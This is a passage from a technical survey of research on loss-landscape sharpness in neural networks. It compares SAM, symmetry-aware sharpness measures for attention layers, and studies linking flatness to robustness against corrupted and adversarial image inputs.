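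Two different networks reach this minimum. One has four active neurons, which respond to the four combinations of the first two entries, and it is right on every possible string. The other memorises the training strings by giving each one its own neuron, which is inactive for every other string. This is possible because every string is a corner of a cube, so a plane can separate it from all the others. For a string the network has not seen, no neuron is active and the output is 0, which counts as an error.

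The trace can't distinguish the two because its formula contains gradients only at the training examples. The memorising network also has the least possible tolerance for input noise, since flipping one entry of a training string changes the output from the correct answer to 0 unless the result is another training string. This doesn't contradict Hahn and Rofin's theorem, which concerns transformers and averages sensitivity over all strings, because the memorising network gives the same output on nearly all of them.

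The result depends on small details of the architecture. Without biases, the boundary at which a neuron switches on has to pass through the origin, so a neuron that is inactive for a string is usually active for its mirror image. Such a neuron can't single out one string. Wen and colleagues prove that all the flattest solutions for networks without biases generalise, given somewhat more than $d$ training examples.

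They then trained four versions of the network with SAM, using a batch size of 1, for which theory predicts that SAM reduces the trace:

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM find one that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | yes | yes |
| Biases | no | no |
| Simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

When the network had biases and was trained on 100 examples, SAM, which minimises sharpness, reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse. Its test accuracy began to fall after 4,000 passes through the data.

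### Why SAM's success does not settle the question

The last row of the table is the most surprising. With layer normalisation, a memorising network and a network that is always right are again equally flat, yet SAM found a solution that generalised almost perfectly. It did so again when Wen and colleagues fixed the size of the first layer's weights, so that training could not lower the sharpness by enlarging them. Flatness alone can't have selected the good solution, because the memorising network is just as flat. Something else about SAM's path through weight space must have made the difference, and Wen and colleagues leave open what it was.

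In vision transformers, SAM made the minimum much flatter and also raised accuracy on clean and corrupted images. But SAM also changed the size of the weights and the share of active neurons, so the accuracy gains may have come from the flatness, from either of these other changes, or from one that nobody measured. Chen and colleagues did not test whether flattening a ViT by another method also raises accuracy.

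Jiang and colleagues had warned that this kind of experiment doesn't directly test whether a measure matters. Adding the measure to the training objective also changes the course of training, and the optimiser's own biases can't be switched off for comparison. A failure wouldn't have proved flatness irrelevant either, since ordinary training might already have produced as much of it as was useful.

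SAM minimises sharpness and improves generalisation, but Wen and colleagues showed that this doesn't imply low sharpness causes the improvement. They used two-layer networks and one artificial task, so low sharpness could still be why SAM works in large transformers.

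## Sharpness measures that allow for the symmetries of attention

The weak and negative correlations that Andriushchenko and colleagues found could mean that sharpness has little to do with test error. They could also mean that the usual measures don't suit transformers, as *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) argues. Adaptive sharpness corrects for rescaling individual weights, but in an attention layer we can also mix weights with one another without changing what the network computes.

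### Mixing the coordinates of queries and keys

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. We can therefore insert any invertible matrix $A$ between them, as long as we also insert its inverse:

$$(W_Q A)(W_K A^{-\top})^\top = W_Q A A^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top .$$

A diagonal $A$ stretches some coordinates of the queries and shrinks the same coordinates of the keys. Other choices of $A$ can also mix the coordinates. The same symmetry applies to the value matrix and the output matrix that follows it. Da Silva and colleagues calculate that in a layer with one attention head and square matrices, these symmetries make half of the weight space redundant. In real layers each head's matrices are narrower, so the redundant share falls to $1/(2H)$ with $H$ heads, or about 4% for the 12 heads of a ViT-B.

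For a small example, take the loss $\tfrac12\|W_Q W_K^\top - I\|_F^2$ with two-by-two matrices, where $I$ is the identity. The original weights are $W_Q = W_K = I$. Rescaling with a diagonal $A$ gives $W_Q = \text{diag}(10, 1)$ and $W_K = \text{diag}(0.1, 1)$. Mixing the coordinates gives, for instance,

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

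All three pairs have product $I$ and zero loss. The table shows the average rise in loss under small weight noise, in units of $\rho^2$.

| Weights | Equal noise on every weight | Noise proportional to each weight (adaptive) | Noise shaped by the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Rescaled | 102 | 2 | 4 |
| Mixed | 22 | 20 | 4 |

In this example adaptive sharpness equals $\rho^2\sum_c \|q_c\|^2\|k_c\|^2$, where $q_c$ and $k_c$ are the $c$-th columns of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. If we multiply $q_c$ by 10 and divide $k_c$ by 10, the sum stays the same. But mixing changes the columns' squared lengths to 1 and 10 in $W_Q$ and to 10 and 1 in $W_K$, so the sum grows from 2 to 20. In the last column of the table, the noise on each row of $W_Q$ has covariance $\rho^2 W_Q^\top W_Q$, and likewise for $W_K$. This noise changes along with the weights, so its effect is the same for every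 $A$.

The three pairs would also respond identically to a noisy image, so the tenfold difference in adaptive sharpness doesn't reflect any difference in robustness. In *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2023) tested whether such differences matter for training. Their method, teleportation, uses a symmetry to jump to different weights with the same loss and then resumes training. Jumping to flatter points had a negligible effect on validation loss.

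Trained networks may not contain weights as lopsided as the mixed pair. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 4 for the original pair, 102 for the rescaled one and 22 for the mixed one. Rotating both matrices leaves this sum unchanged, so weight decay doesn't limit rotations, but they may distort adaptive sharpness much less. For $W_Q = W_K = \text{diag}(2, 1)$, rotating both by 45 degrees lowers adaptive sharpness from 17 to 12.5. *Directions That Don't Drift* (Guerrero, 2026) removes all but this rotational freedom during training by keeping the columns of each matrix perpendicular and of length one. Guerrero did not measure sharpness. The method raised accuracy in small CIFAR-10 experiments, but the whole gain was attributed, on the basis of an ablation, to the way it sets the step size.

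### Sharpness along geodesics

Da Silva and colleagues treat all equivalent weights as a single point and measure sharpness in the space of these points. They need a measure of length that gives equivalent changes the same size. For small changes $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_K$, one choice is

$$\|\Delta\|^2_{\text{inv}} = \operatorname{tr}\!\big((W_Q^\top W_Q)^{-1}\Delta_Q^\top\Delta_Q + (W_K^\top W_K)^{-1}\Delta_K^\top\Delta_K\big).$$

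If both matrices were single numbers, this would be $(\Delta_Q/W_Q)^2 + (\Delta_K/W_K)^2$, the relative change that adaptive sharpness uses. Their alternative, the mixed metric, adds up how far each change moves the product $W_Q W_K^\top$:

$$\|\Delta\|^2_{\text{mix}} = \|\Delta_Q W_K^\top\|_F^2 + \|W_Q \Delta_K^\top\|_F^2 .$$

They allow only starting directions $\xi$ that are perpendicular, under the chosen metric, to the directions of the symmetry. From the current weights $w$ they follow a *geodesic* $\gamma_\xi$, the equivalent of a straight line in a curved space, for one unit of time. Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss that they can reach in this way, averaged over batches:

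$$S_{\text{geo}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\xi\| \le \rho} L(\gamma_\xi(1)) - L(w)\Big].$$

For the two-weight network $f(x) = uvx$ with loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, the worst geodesic under the first metric multiplies both weights by $e^{\rho/\sqrt2}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, this raises the loss from 0 to 0.53 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. The worst change under adaptive sharpness multiplies both weights by $1 + \rho/\sqrt2$ and raises the loss to 0.35 at both points. Both measures therefore allow for rescaling, and they differ here only because the geodesic goes further in the same direction for the same $\rho$. In attention layers, geodesic sharpness also allows for mixing.

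No exact formula for the geodesics of attention layers is known, so da Silva and colleagues approximate them to second order. They consider adaptive sharpness more appropriate for the transformer's other layers, whose symmetries are simpler.

### Stronger correlations, but with both signs

Da Silva and colleagues tested three sets of models. They trained 50 diagonal linear networks on a task in which 90% of the inputs were irrelevant, and they reused the 72 CLIP models and 35 of the BERT models from earlier studies. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between worst-case sharpness and the generalisation gap. For the diagonal networks, the test loss serves as the gap.

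| Models | Adaptive | Geodesic, first metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness had the stronger correlation in every row. If there were no true correlation, the measured correlation across 35 independent models would fall between about −0.23 and 0.23 in 95% of cases, so the BERT result is probably real, although modest.

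Allowing for the symmetries of attention made the CLIP correlation more negative, but the correlation should have become positive if the symmetries had been hiding a benefit of flatness. In about 85% of pairs of CLIP models, the one with the higher geodesic sharpness had the smaller gap. But in 69% of pairs of BERT models, the one that was sharper under the mixed metric had the larger gap.

In a plain-language summary for the ICML conference, da Silva and colleagues write that sharpness is still a useful concept once we correct for the symmetries. In the paper, they are more cautious and say that the changing sign limits the measure's use for prediction until researchers understand why the sign changes. The results support the claim that geodesic sharpness contains information about generalisation, but not that flatter transformers generalise better.

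The sign may change because it depends on the data. In the diagonal networks, solutions that rely evenly on all inputs have low worst-case sharpness. They do badly on this task but could do well where every input matters.

Part of the CLIP result may also come from using the generalisation gap instead of test error. A model with 5% training error and 25% test error has a gap of 20 points, while one with 20% and 26% has a gap of 6 points but makes more mistakes on new images. A model that stopped further from a minimum tends to have a higher training error, a smaller gap and a steeper loss around it, which could produce a negative correlation even if sharp curvature had no benefit. For the same 72 models, Andriushchenko and colleagues found almost no correlation between adaptive sharpness and ImageNet test error, while Da Silva and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 with the gap.

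The BERT models provide cleaner evidence because they differ only in their random seed. However, they all do about equally well on MNLI, so the measure ranks models that differ only slightly there. They differ widely on HANS, the set of misleading sentence pairs, which da Silva and colleagues did not test.

### Rényi sharpness and the spread of the curvature

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose that generalisation depends on how unevenly the curvature is spread over the directions in weight space. They take the Hessian of one layer, divide each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by the sum of all of them to get a share $p_i$, and compute

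$$S_{\text{Rényi}} = -\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\alpha},$$

where the order $\alpha$ sets how much the largest eigenvalues count. The value is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

Multiplying a whole layer by a constant and compensating in other layers multiplies that layer's Hessian by a single number, which cancels in the shares. Rényi sharpness is therefore exactly invariant to this rescaling in rectifier networks and approximately invariant in vision transformers, which use a slightly different activation function. It isn't invariant to changes inside a layer. In the two-by-two example, the Hessian for $W_Q$ has four equal eigenvalues at the original weights. At both the rescaled and the mixed weights, two eigenvalues account for almost all the curvature. With $\alpha = 2$, Rényi sharpness rises from −1.39 to about −0.71 in both cases, although the attention scores stay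 the same.

Rényi sharpness also doesn't depend on the overall size of the curvature. A minimum where every eigenvalue is 100 has the same score as one where every eigenvalue is 1, although the loss rises a hundred times as fast around the first. Rényi sharpness may still predict generalisation, but it doesn't measure sharpness in the usual sense.

Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on small image datasets, and one simple vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Within each architecture they varied the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay. They report that Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than six other measures, including the Hessian trace and adaptive sharpness. But they tried several values of $\alpha$ and plotted the one with the highest correlation. This favours their measure, although they also searched over 13 perturbation sizes for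 adaptive sharpness. They suggest choosing $\alpha$ in advance from the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, and this rule agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. They developed the rule on the same experiments, so it still needs to be tested on new models.

They also built a variant of SAM that penalises an approximation of Rényi sharpness. A pre-trained ViT-B/16 fine-tuned with this variant on CIFAR-100 reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for SAM and 88.3% for ordinary training. The approximation replaces the Hessian with squared gradients, so this small advantage over SAM is only indirect evidence for the measure.

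### Curvature relative to the predictions

A third proposal compares the curvature of the loss with the effect of the weights on the network's predictions. The *Fisher information matrix* $G$ describes how much the predicted probabilities change when the weights change slightly. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define

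$$S_{\text{Fisher}} = \operatorname{tr}(G^{-1}H).$$

Under a smooth change of coordinates with Jacobian $J$, $G$ becomes $J^{-\top}GJ^{-1}$ and, at a minimum of the loss, $H$ becomes $J^{-\top}HJ^{-1}$. The product $G^{-1}H$ then becomes $JG^{-1}HJ^{-1}$, which has the same trace. In theory, rescaling, mixing and every other smooth reparametrisation therefore leave the trace unchanged.

The proof requires $G$ to be invertible, but a continuous symmetry makes it singular. Moving along the symmetry leaves every prediction unchanged, so $G$ is zero in that direction. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* describes this degeneracy for attention. For the two-weight network trained on one example with squared loss, $G$ and $H$ are the same matrix at every minimum, with one eigenvalue equal to zero. If we leave out the zero direction, the Fisher measure is 1 at every minimum, so it is invariant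 but can't rank the minima.

In practice Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonal entries and add a small constant $\lambda$ to avoid dividing by zero:

$$\hat S_{\text{Fisher}} = \sum_i \frac{H_{ii}}{G_{ii} + \lambda}.$$

Without $\lambda$, this version would, like adaptive sharpness, stay the same when single weights are rescaled but not when weights are mixed. With $\lambda$, any weight whose Fisher entry is far below $\lambda$ contributes its ordinary curvature divided by a constant, which changes when the weights are rescaled. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is only approximately invariant.

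They tested a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They varied the optimiser, batch size and learning rate, and report that the measure tracked generalisation where the ordinary trace did not. They did not test transformers.

### What a useful measure would have to predict

Giving equivalent networks the same score is only a minimum requirement. Training error meets it too, but can't rank networks that all fit their training data perfectly.

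To make a real prediction, a researcher would fix the definition of sharpness, its settings and the expected sign of the correlation on one group of models, then rank another group without adjusting them. Geodesic sharpness fails this test on the existing results. Under the mixed metric, someone who learned from the CLIP models that sharper is better would choose the wrong BERT model in 69% of pairs.

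The measure would also have to work across training recipes. Sharpness often reflects the learning rate, so a correlation among models with different learning rates may only show which rate suited the task. A fair test would compare models both within and across recipes, and check whether the measure improves on predictions made from the recipe alone.

Da Silva, Zhang and Ahmed and their colleagues relate their measures only to performance on ordinary test data. To study noise robustness, researchers would also need to measure accuracy on corrupted inputs. Accuracy on clean images already predicts much of the accuracy on corrupted ones, so the most informative test would compare transformers with equal clean accuracy to see which loses less accuracy when noise is added.

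## Flatness tested against corrupted and adversarial inputs

Two studies from 2025 measured the sharpness of networks and then tested the same networks on corrupted data. One found that sharper networks were often more robust, while the other found a strong link between flatter loss landscapes and robustness.

### Sharper networks that handle corruption better

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares ordinary training to training with weight decay, augmentation, SAM and combinations of these, using ResNet-18, VGG-19 (an older convolutional network) and a ViT on small images. For each of ten random seeds, all versions started from the same weights and were given the data in the same order, so differences between them come from the training method.

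They used three measures of sharpness:

- *Relative flatness* multiplies the curvature in the last layer by the size of that layer's weights. High values mean a sharp minimum, so the name *relative sharpness* is clearer.
- The *Fisher–Rao norm* depends on how fast the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion.
- *SAM-sharpness* is the average change in loss over 100 small changes to the weights.

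The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. The training accuracies are the test accuracies plus the reported gaps. Calibration error is the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so 0.186 means a difference of 18.6 percentage points.

| Network and training | Relative sharpness | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
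| ResNet-18, ordinary | 35 | 100 | 72.0 | 58.6 | 0.186 |
| ResNet-18, SAM | 75 | 100 | 79.4 | 66.3 | 0.108 |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 2,903 | 99 | 88.6 | 68.8 | 0.077 |
| ResNet-18, both | 4,971 | 98 | 90.8 | 71.4 | 0.014 |
| ViT, ordinary | 347 | 100 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 0.308 |
| ViT, SAM | 1,459 | 100 | 60.0 | 54.8 | 0.276 |
| ViT, augmentation | 38,466 | 74 | 72.4 | 64.1 | 0.019 |
| ViT, both | 18,413 | 66 | 66.8 | 60.5 | 0.030 |

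For the ResNet, each successive row of the table shows a sharper minimum and higher accuracy on corrupted images. Clean accuracy rises too, and the share of it that survives corruption is 81% with ordinary training, 84% with SAM and 79% with both methods. The sharper networks are therefore better classifiers overall, but they aren't clearly more tolerant of corruption.

On CIFAR-10, SAM made the ViT sharper by all three measures without improving its accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, SAM raised that accuracy from 25.9% to 27.6%, but the increase in sharpness was not statistically significant.

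The ordinary ViT was about ten times as sharp as the ordinary ResNet, yet it kept 90% of its clean accuracy under corruption, while the ResNet kept 81%. This is weak evidence for the puzzling combination of sharpness and robustness in transformers. The ViT was less accurate on both clean and corrupted images, and a weak classifier may keep a larger share of its accuracy because it only gets the easiest images right. Mason-Williams and colleagues also warn against comparing sharpness across architectures.

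The one language model tested was a four-layer transformer that guesses which country a name comes from. Training it on names with simulated typing errors raised its relative sharpness from 14 to 218 and its test accuracy from 87.6% to 88.8%. It was not tested on misspelt names.

One proposal is that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In one experiment, small networks learned to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. Moving the circles closer together made the minima sharper, although every network still classified all the test points correctly. It must also have made the networks less tolerant of noise, because a smaller push could then move a point across the boundary. So the sharper networks were also more fragile, but the spacing of the data caused both the sharpness and the fragility.

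The learning rate gives the opposite pattern from augmentation:

| VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 | Relative sharpness | Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001, ordinary | 7.4 | 78.2 | 64.3 |
| Learning rate 0.01, ordinary | 0.8 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, augmentation and SAM | 1,609 | 90.3 | 71.3 |

A higher learning rate made VGG-19 flatter and more accurate on corrupted images. Combining augmentation with SAM improved that accuracy by about the same amount but made the network far sharper. The two resulting networks differ in sharpness by a factor of about 2,000.

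### Gentle landscapes in quantised models

In *Loss Landscape Analysis for Reliable Quantized ML Models for Scientific Sensing*, Baldi, Campos and colleagues (2025) studied two small networks for scientific instruments, neither of which is a transformer. ECON-T compresses sensor data from a particle detector, and the part they analysed has 2,288 weights. The Fusion model, a convolutional network, estimates the strength of a plasma instability from camera images.

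Both networks must run on small chips, so their weights are *quantised*, or rounded to a limited set of values. Baldi and colleagues used 3 to 12 bits per weight and trained each version three times. They measured three features of the landscape: the Hessian trace, the similarity between the outputs of separately trained copies, and whether a low-loss path connects those copies. Then they added Gaussian noise to the inputs or set random pixels to their highest or lowest value. They also tested bit flips in the weights, which radiation can cause, by flipping the bits that would do the most damage.

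They compared ordinary training with training that added a Jacobian or an orthogonal penalty. The *Jacobian* penalty, $\delta\|J(x)\|_F^2$, directly discourages sensitivity to the input, since $J$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the input. The *orthogonal* penalty, $\delta\|W^\top W - I\|_F$, pushes each weight matrix $W$ towards preserving the length of its input.

For ECON-T, the orthogonal penalty gave flatter, better connected minima and more robustness to both kinds of input noise, but somewhat worse performance on clean data. The Jacobian penalty helped less, although it targets input sensitivity directly. Versions with fewer bits also tended to be flatter and more robust, though the benefit against bit flips was less clear at 3 or 4 bits.

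The Fusion model fits the main finding less well. At high precision, both penalties made it more robust to input noise but led to steeper minima. At low precision, it handled input noise better than at high precision but suffered more from flipped bits. So in this network, robustness to input changes rose as robustness to weight changes fell.

Baldi and colleagues suggest that designers can use the loss landscape to choose a robust configuration before testing on noisy data. But for the Fusion model at high precision, a designer who relied on the Hessian trace would have chosen the less robust version. The designer might have avoided this mistake by using the other two measures, but would need to know in advance which measure to trust.

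### How confidence hides curvature

The two studies used different networks, tasks and measures, so no single factor can explain the whole disagreement. The loss function is one likely factor. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula showing how much relative sharpness depends on a classifier's confidence.

Write a classifier as a feature extractor $\phi$ followed by a linear layer $w$ and a softmax. For one input $x$, let $\hat y_j$ be the predicted probability of class $j$. The second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores $w\phi(x)$ is $\text{diag}(\hat y) - \hat y\hat y^\top$. The scores are linear in $w$, so the Hessian for the last layer is

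$$H = \big(\text{diag}(\hat y) - \hat y \hat y^\top\big) \otimes \phi\phi^\top ,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. Multiplying the trace by the squared size of the weights gives the relative sharpness,

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \operatorname{tr}(H) = \|w\|^2 \,\|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_j \hat y_j(1 - \hat y_j).$$

This is a simplified version of the measure that Mason-Williams and colleagues used, and an upper bound on it. The sum is close to zero when the classifier is nearly certain. If all the remaining probability goes to one other class, the sum rises from 0.0002 at 99.99% confidence to 0.02 at 99%, so a small loss of confidence can make a network look a hundred times sharper.

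The ordinary ResNet-18 in the CIFAR-10 experiments had a training loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to 99.99% confidence in the correct class. Augmentation makes the training images harder to fit and usually lowers a network's confidence. Lower confidence alone could produce much of the 84-fold rise in relative sharpness. It would also explain why the sharper networks were better calibrated, since the ordinary ones were far too confident.

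The augmented ViT had a training accuracy of only 74%, so it was probably well short of a minimum, and its sharpness is weak evidence of that minimum's shape.

Another result from Mason-Williams and colleagues suggests that the Fisher–Rao norm has a similar problem. They trained ResNet-18 on partly or fully random labels, then measured sharpness using the correct ones. With fully random labels, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283, but relative sharpness only from 34 to 47. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on the slope of the loss, which is steep when a network confidently predicts a different label, whereas the formula for $\kappa$ doesn't include the label.

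Confidence affects the quantised models' results less, because these models predict numbers and ECON-T was trained with a variant of squared error, whose curvature doesn't vanish as the fit improves. But Baldi and colleagues used the ordinary Hessian trace, which rescaling can change. In the two-weight network $f(x) = uvx$, an orthogonal penalty would move the weights $(10, 0.1)$ towards $(1, 1)$, which flattens the minimum without changing the response to noise. The same penalty can reduce noise when it stops a layer from amplifying its input. It could therefore cause both the flatter minimum and the robustness, without the flatness causing the robustness.

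Confidence may also help explain why SAM raised the relative sharpness of these small networks but made Chen and colleagues' ViT much flatter on ImageNet. Without SAM, their ViT still had a training loss of 0.65, so its predictions on the training images were far from certain, and high confidence had not made its curvature vanish.

### What flatness guarantees against an attack

Walter and colleagues use relative sharpness to bound the damage an attacker can do with a small change to the input. Their argument builds on the linear model, in which a change to the input has the same effect as a change to the weights.

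Suppose an attacker moves an input from $x$ to $\xi$, a distance of at most $\delta$. If the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant $L$, the features move by at most $L\delta$. If the features also have length at least $r$, there is an orthogonal matrix $A$ such that

$$\phi(\xi) = \phi(x) + \Delta A\phi(x), \qquad \Delta \le \frac{L\delta}{r}.$$

The last layer is linear, so it gives the same scores as if the features had stayed the same and its weights had changed:

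$$w\big(\phi(x) + \Delta A\phi(x)\big) = (w + \Delta wA)\,\phi(x).$$

A flat minimum limits the effect of that weight change. For inputs of length at most 1, $k$ classes and $m$ features, Walter and colleagues obtain

$$\ell(\xi) - \ell(x) \;\le\; \frac{\delta^2 L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa \;+\; \frac{\delta^3}{24r^3}\,k m L^6 .$$

The first term shrinks as the network gets flatter, but the second doesn't depend on flatness. Here are the two terms for ten classes and 512 features, as in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with $L = r = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$:

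| Size of the change $\delta$ | Term that depends on sharpness | Other term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

At $\delta = 0.1$, even a perfectly flat point would lower the bound only from 0.22 to 0.21. Doubling $L$ would multiply the second term by 64. The guarantee is therefore *local*, meaning that flatness at an input limits the damage from very small changes to that input but guarantees almost nothing about larger ones. Walter and colleagues don't present the bound as a tight practical guarantee. The bound also leaves out the slope of the loss, which is zero for every training example only if the network fits them all perfectly.

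### Flat regions where the network is wrong

To change sharpness without retraining, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor $s$. Apart from any bias terms, this changes the confidence and the curvature but not the predicted classes. The effect is easy to see with two classes. Let the *margin* be the score of the correct class minus that of the other, before scaling:

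| Margin | Loss with $s = 1$ | Loss with $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (original input) | 0.13 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| 0 (decision boundary) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1 (wrong class) | 1.31 | 10.0 |

The second classifier has a much flatter loss around the original input, but both make their first mistake at the same point. In tests on ResNet-18, larger values of $s$ likewise kept the loss nearly constant for longer along the path of an attack, until it rose sharply. Flattening a network this way limits the early rise in loss but doesn't prevent any misclassifications.

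Within one unscaled network, the loss stayed stable over a wider region around images with lower sharpness, as we would expect if the network is more confident about images further from the decision boundary. Comparing two networks is less reliable because one may simply produce larger scores.

Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness as attacks grew stronger. It rose to a peak near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. They call the flat region beyond the boundary the "Uncanny Valley". The flatness follows from the formula for $\kappa$, because a prediction with 99.99% confidence has almost no last-layer curvature whether it is right or wrong.

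All these experiments used convolutional networks. The bound only requires a feature extractor with a finite Lipschitz constant, so it can also cover a transformer with bounded token vectors, although the constant may be very large. In rectifier networks made of linear, convolutional and batch normalisation layers, the curvature for each layer's weights comes from the last layer, so if it vanishes there, it vanishes throughout. Walter and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for transformers because attention can add its own curvature. A transformer could therefore have a flat last layer and still be sharp in its query and key weights.

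### From curvature in the weights to curvature in the input

Relative sharpness concerns only the last layer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) connects the loss's curvature in all the weights to its curvature in the input. The paper studies *attributions*, which show how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. If the loss curves strongly with respect to the input, a tiny change to a photograph can produce a very different attribution map.

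Their theorem compares two networks trained by SGD with constant learning rates. Under its assumptions, the network with the higher learning rate has, on average, a lower largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, up to a constant. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Training is close to convergence and stable.
- The loss has second derivatives with respect to both the weights and the inputs.
- The following quantity does not fall as the learning rate rises:

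$$c(x) = \sum_l \frac{\|h_{l-1}(x)\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_x h_{l-1}(x)\|^2}.$$

Here $\theta_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $h_{l-1}$ is that layer's input. In a network of plain successive layers, the chain rule shows where $c$ comes from. Let $g_l$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer $l$, before its activation function. The gradient for that layer's weights has size $\|g_l\|\|h_{l-1}\|$, and the gradient for the input is at most $\|g_l\|\|\theta_l\|\|\nabla_x h_{l-1}\|$. Comparing the two and adding over the layers gives

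$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell\|^2 \ge c(x)\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|^2 .$$

If training makes the loss less sensitive to the weights and $c$ stays the same or grows, this limit on input sensitivity gets tighter. The theorem is the corresponding result for curvature.

The third assumption is the hardest to justify. In the two-weight network at $x = 1$, $c = 1/u^2 + 1/v^2$. Moving $(u, v)$ from $(10, 0.1)$ to $(1, 1)$, as a higher learning rate tends to do, lowers $c$ by the same factor as the largest weight curvature, while the curvature with respect to the input stays at 1. The assumption therefore rules out flattening by rescaling, the case where flatness has no effect on the curvature with respect to the input.

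Transformers usually train with Adam and a changing learning rate, which the theorem doesn't cover. Stable attributions also don't guarantee stable predictions, because a loss with little curvature can still have a steep slope.

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the benefit often doesn't extend to attributions based on softmax attention weights. An attacker can change those weights more when attention can become more concentrated. With two tokens, moving all the attention from one to the other changes the weights by a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If neither token can receive more than 0.7, the largest possible change is 0.57, and if attention must stay uniform, the weights can't change.

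Higher learning rates tend to enlarge the query and key weights, which lets attention become more concentrated. Raising the learning rate can therefore stabilise gradient-based attributions while making attention-based ones less stable. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax in a ViT-B/16 with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one, the stabilising effect returned.

### Why resistance to noise doesn't stop an attacker

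Attention weights that change easily can also harm predictions. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu and colleagues argue that attention makes ViTs tolerant of naturally corrupted patches but vulnerable to adversarial ones, because an adversarial patch can draw the model's attention to itself.

If a token attends equally to 196 patches, each has a weight of 0.5%. Random noise that raises one patch's score by 1 increases its weight to only 1.4%. If an attacker raises the score by 8, the patch receives 94% of the attention and largely determines the output. As a defence, Gu and colleagues propose dividing the scores by a constant to make the softmax less responsive. Dividing by 2 would cut the patch's share in this example to 22%.

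Which architecture looks more robust depends on what the attacker can change. When the attacker can change the whole image slightly, ViTs are not consistently weaker than convolutional networks, but their apparent advantage disappeared when Bai and colleagues matched the training of the two architectures.

Random noise does less harm than an adversarial attack of the same size partly because images have so many pixels, and this applies to any architecture. A 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values. If the nearest decision boundary is roughly flat and lies at distance 1, an attacker can reach it with a change of length 1. Random noise spreads over all directions, and only about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$ of its length points towards the boundary, so it typically needs a length of about 388 to reach it. A network can therefore withstand heavy noise even when a boundary is very close.

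*Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) gives one reason why a nearby decision boundary can be hard to find in a transformer. It tracks the features in the penultimate layer as the input moves in a straight line. The features followed a fairly straight path in convolutional networks, but in transformers they followed a curved path for some images, so the input change did not carry them directly to the decision boundary. After a slight modification moved such an image out of the curved region, its features went straight to a boundary that had been nearby all along. These images therefore resist random noise and simple attacks because the boundary is hard to find, even though it is close.

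The same paper links these nearby boundaries to the transformers' tendency to be underconfident. Less confident predictions have more curvature in the last layer under Walter and colleagues' formula, so a transformer could have a sharp last layer and still withstand random noise. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't fit the small ViT that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained without regularisation. That network was also fairly sharp, but its calibration error of 0.308, perfect training accuracy and 61% test accuracy suggest that it was badly overconfident.
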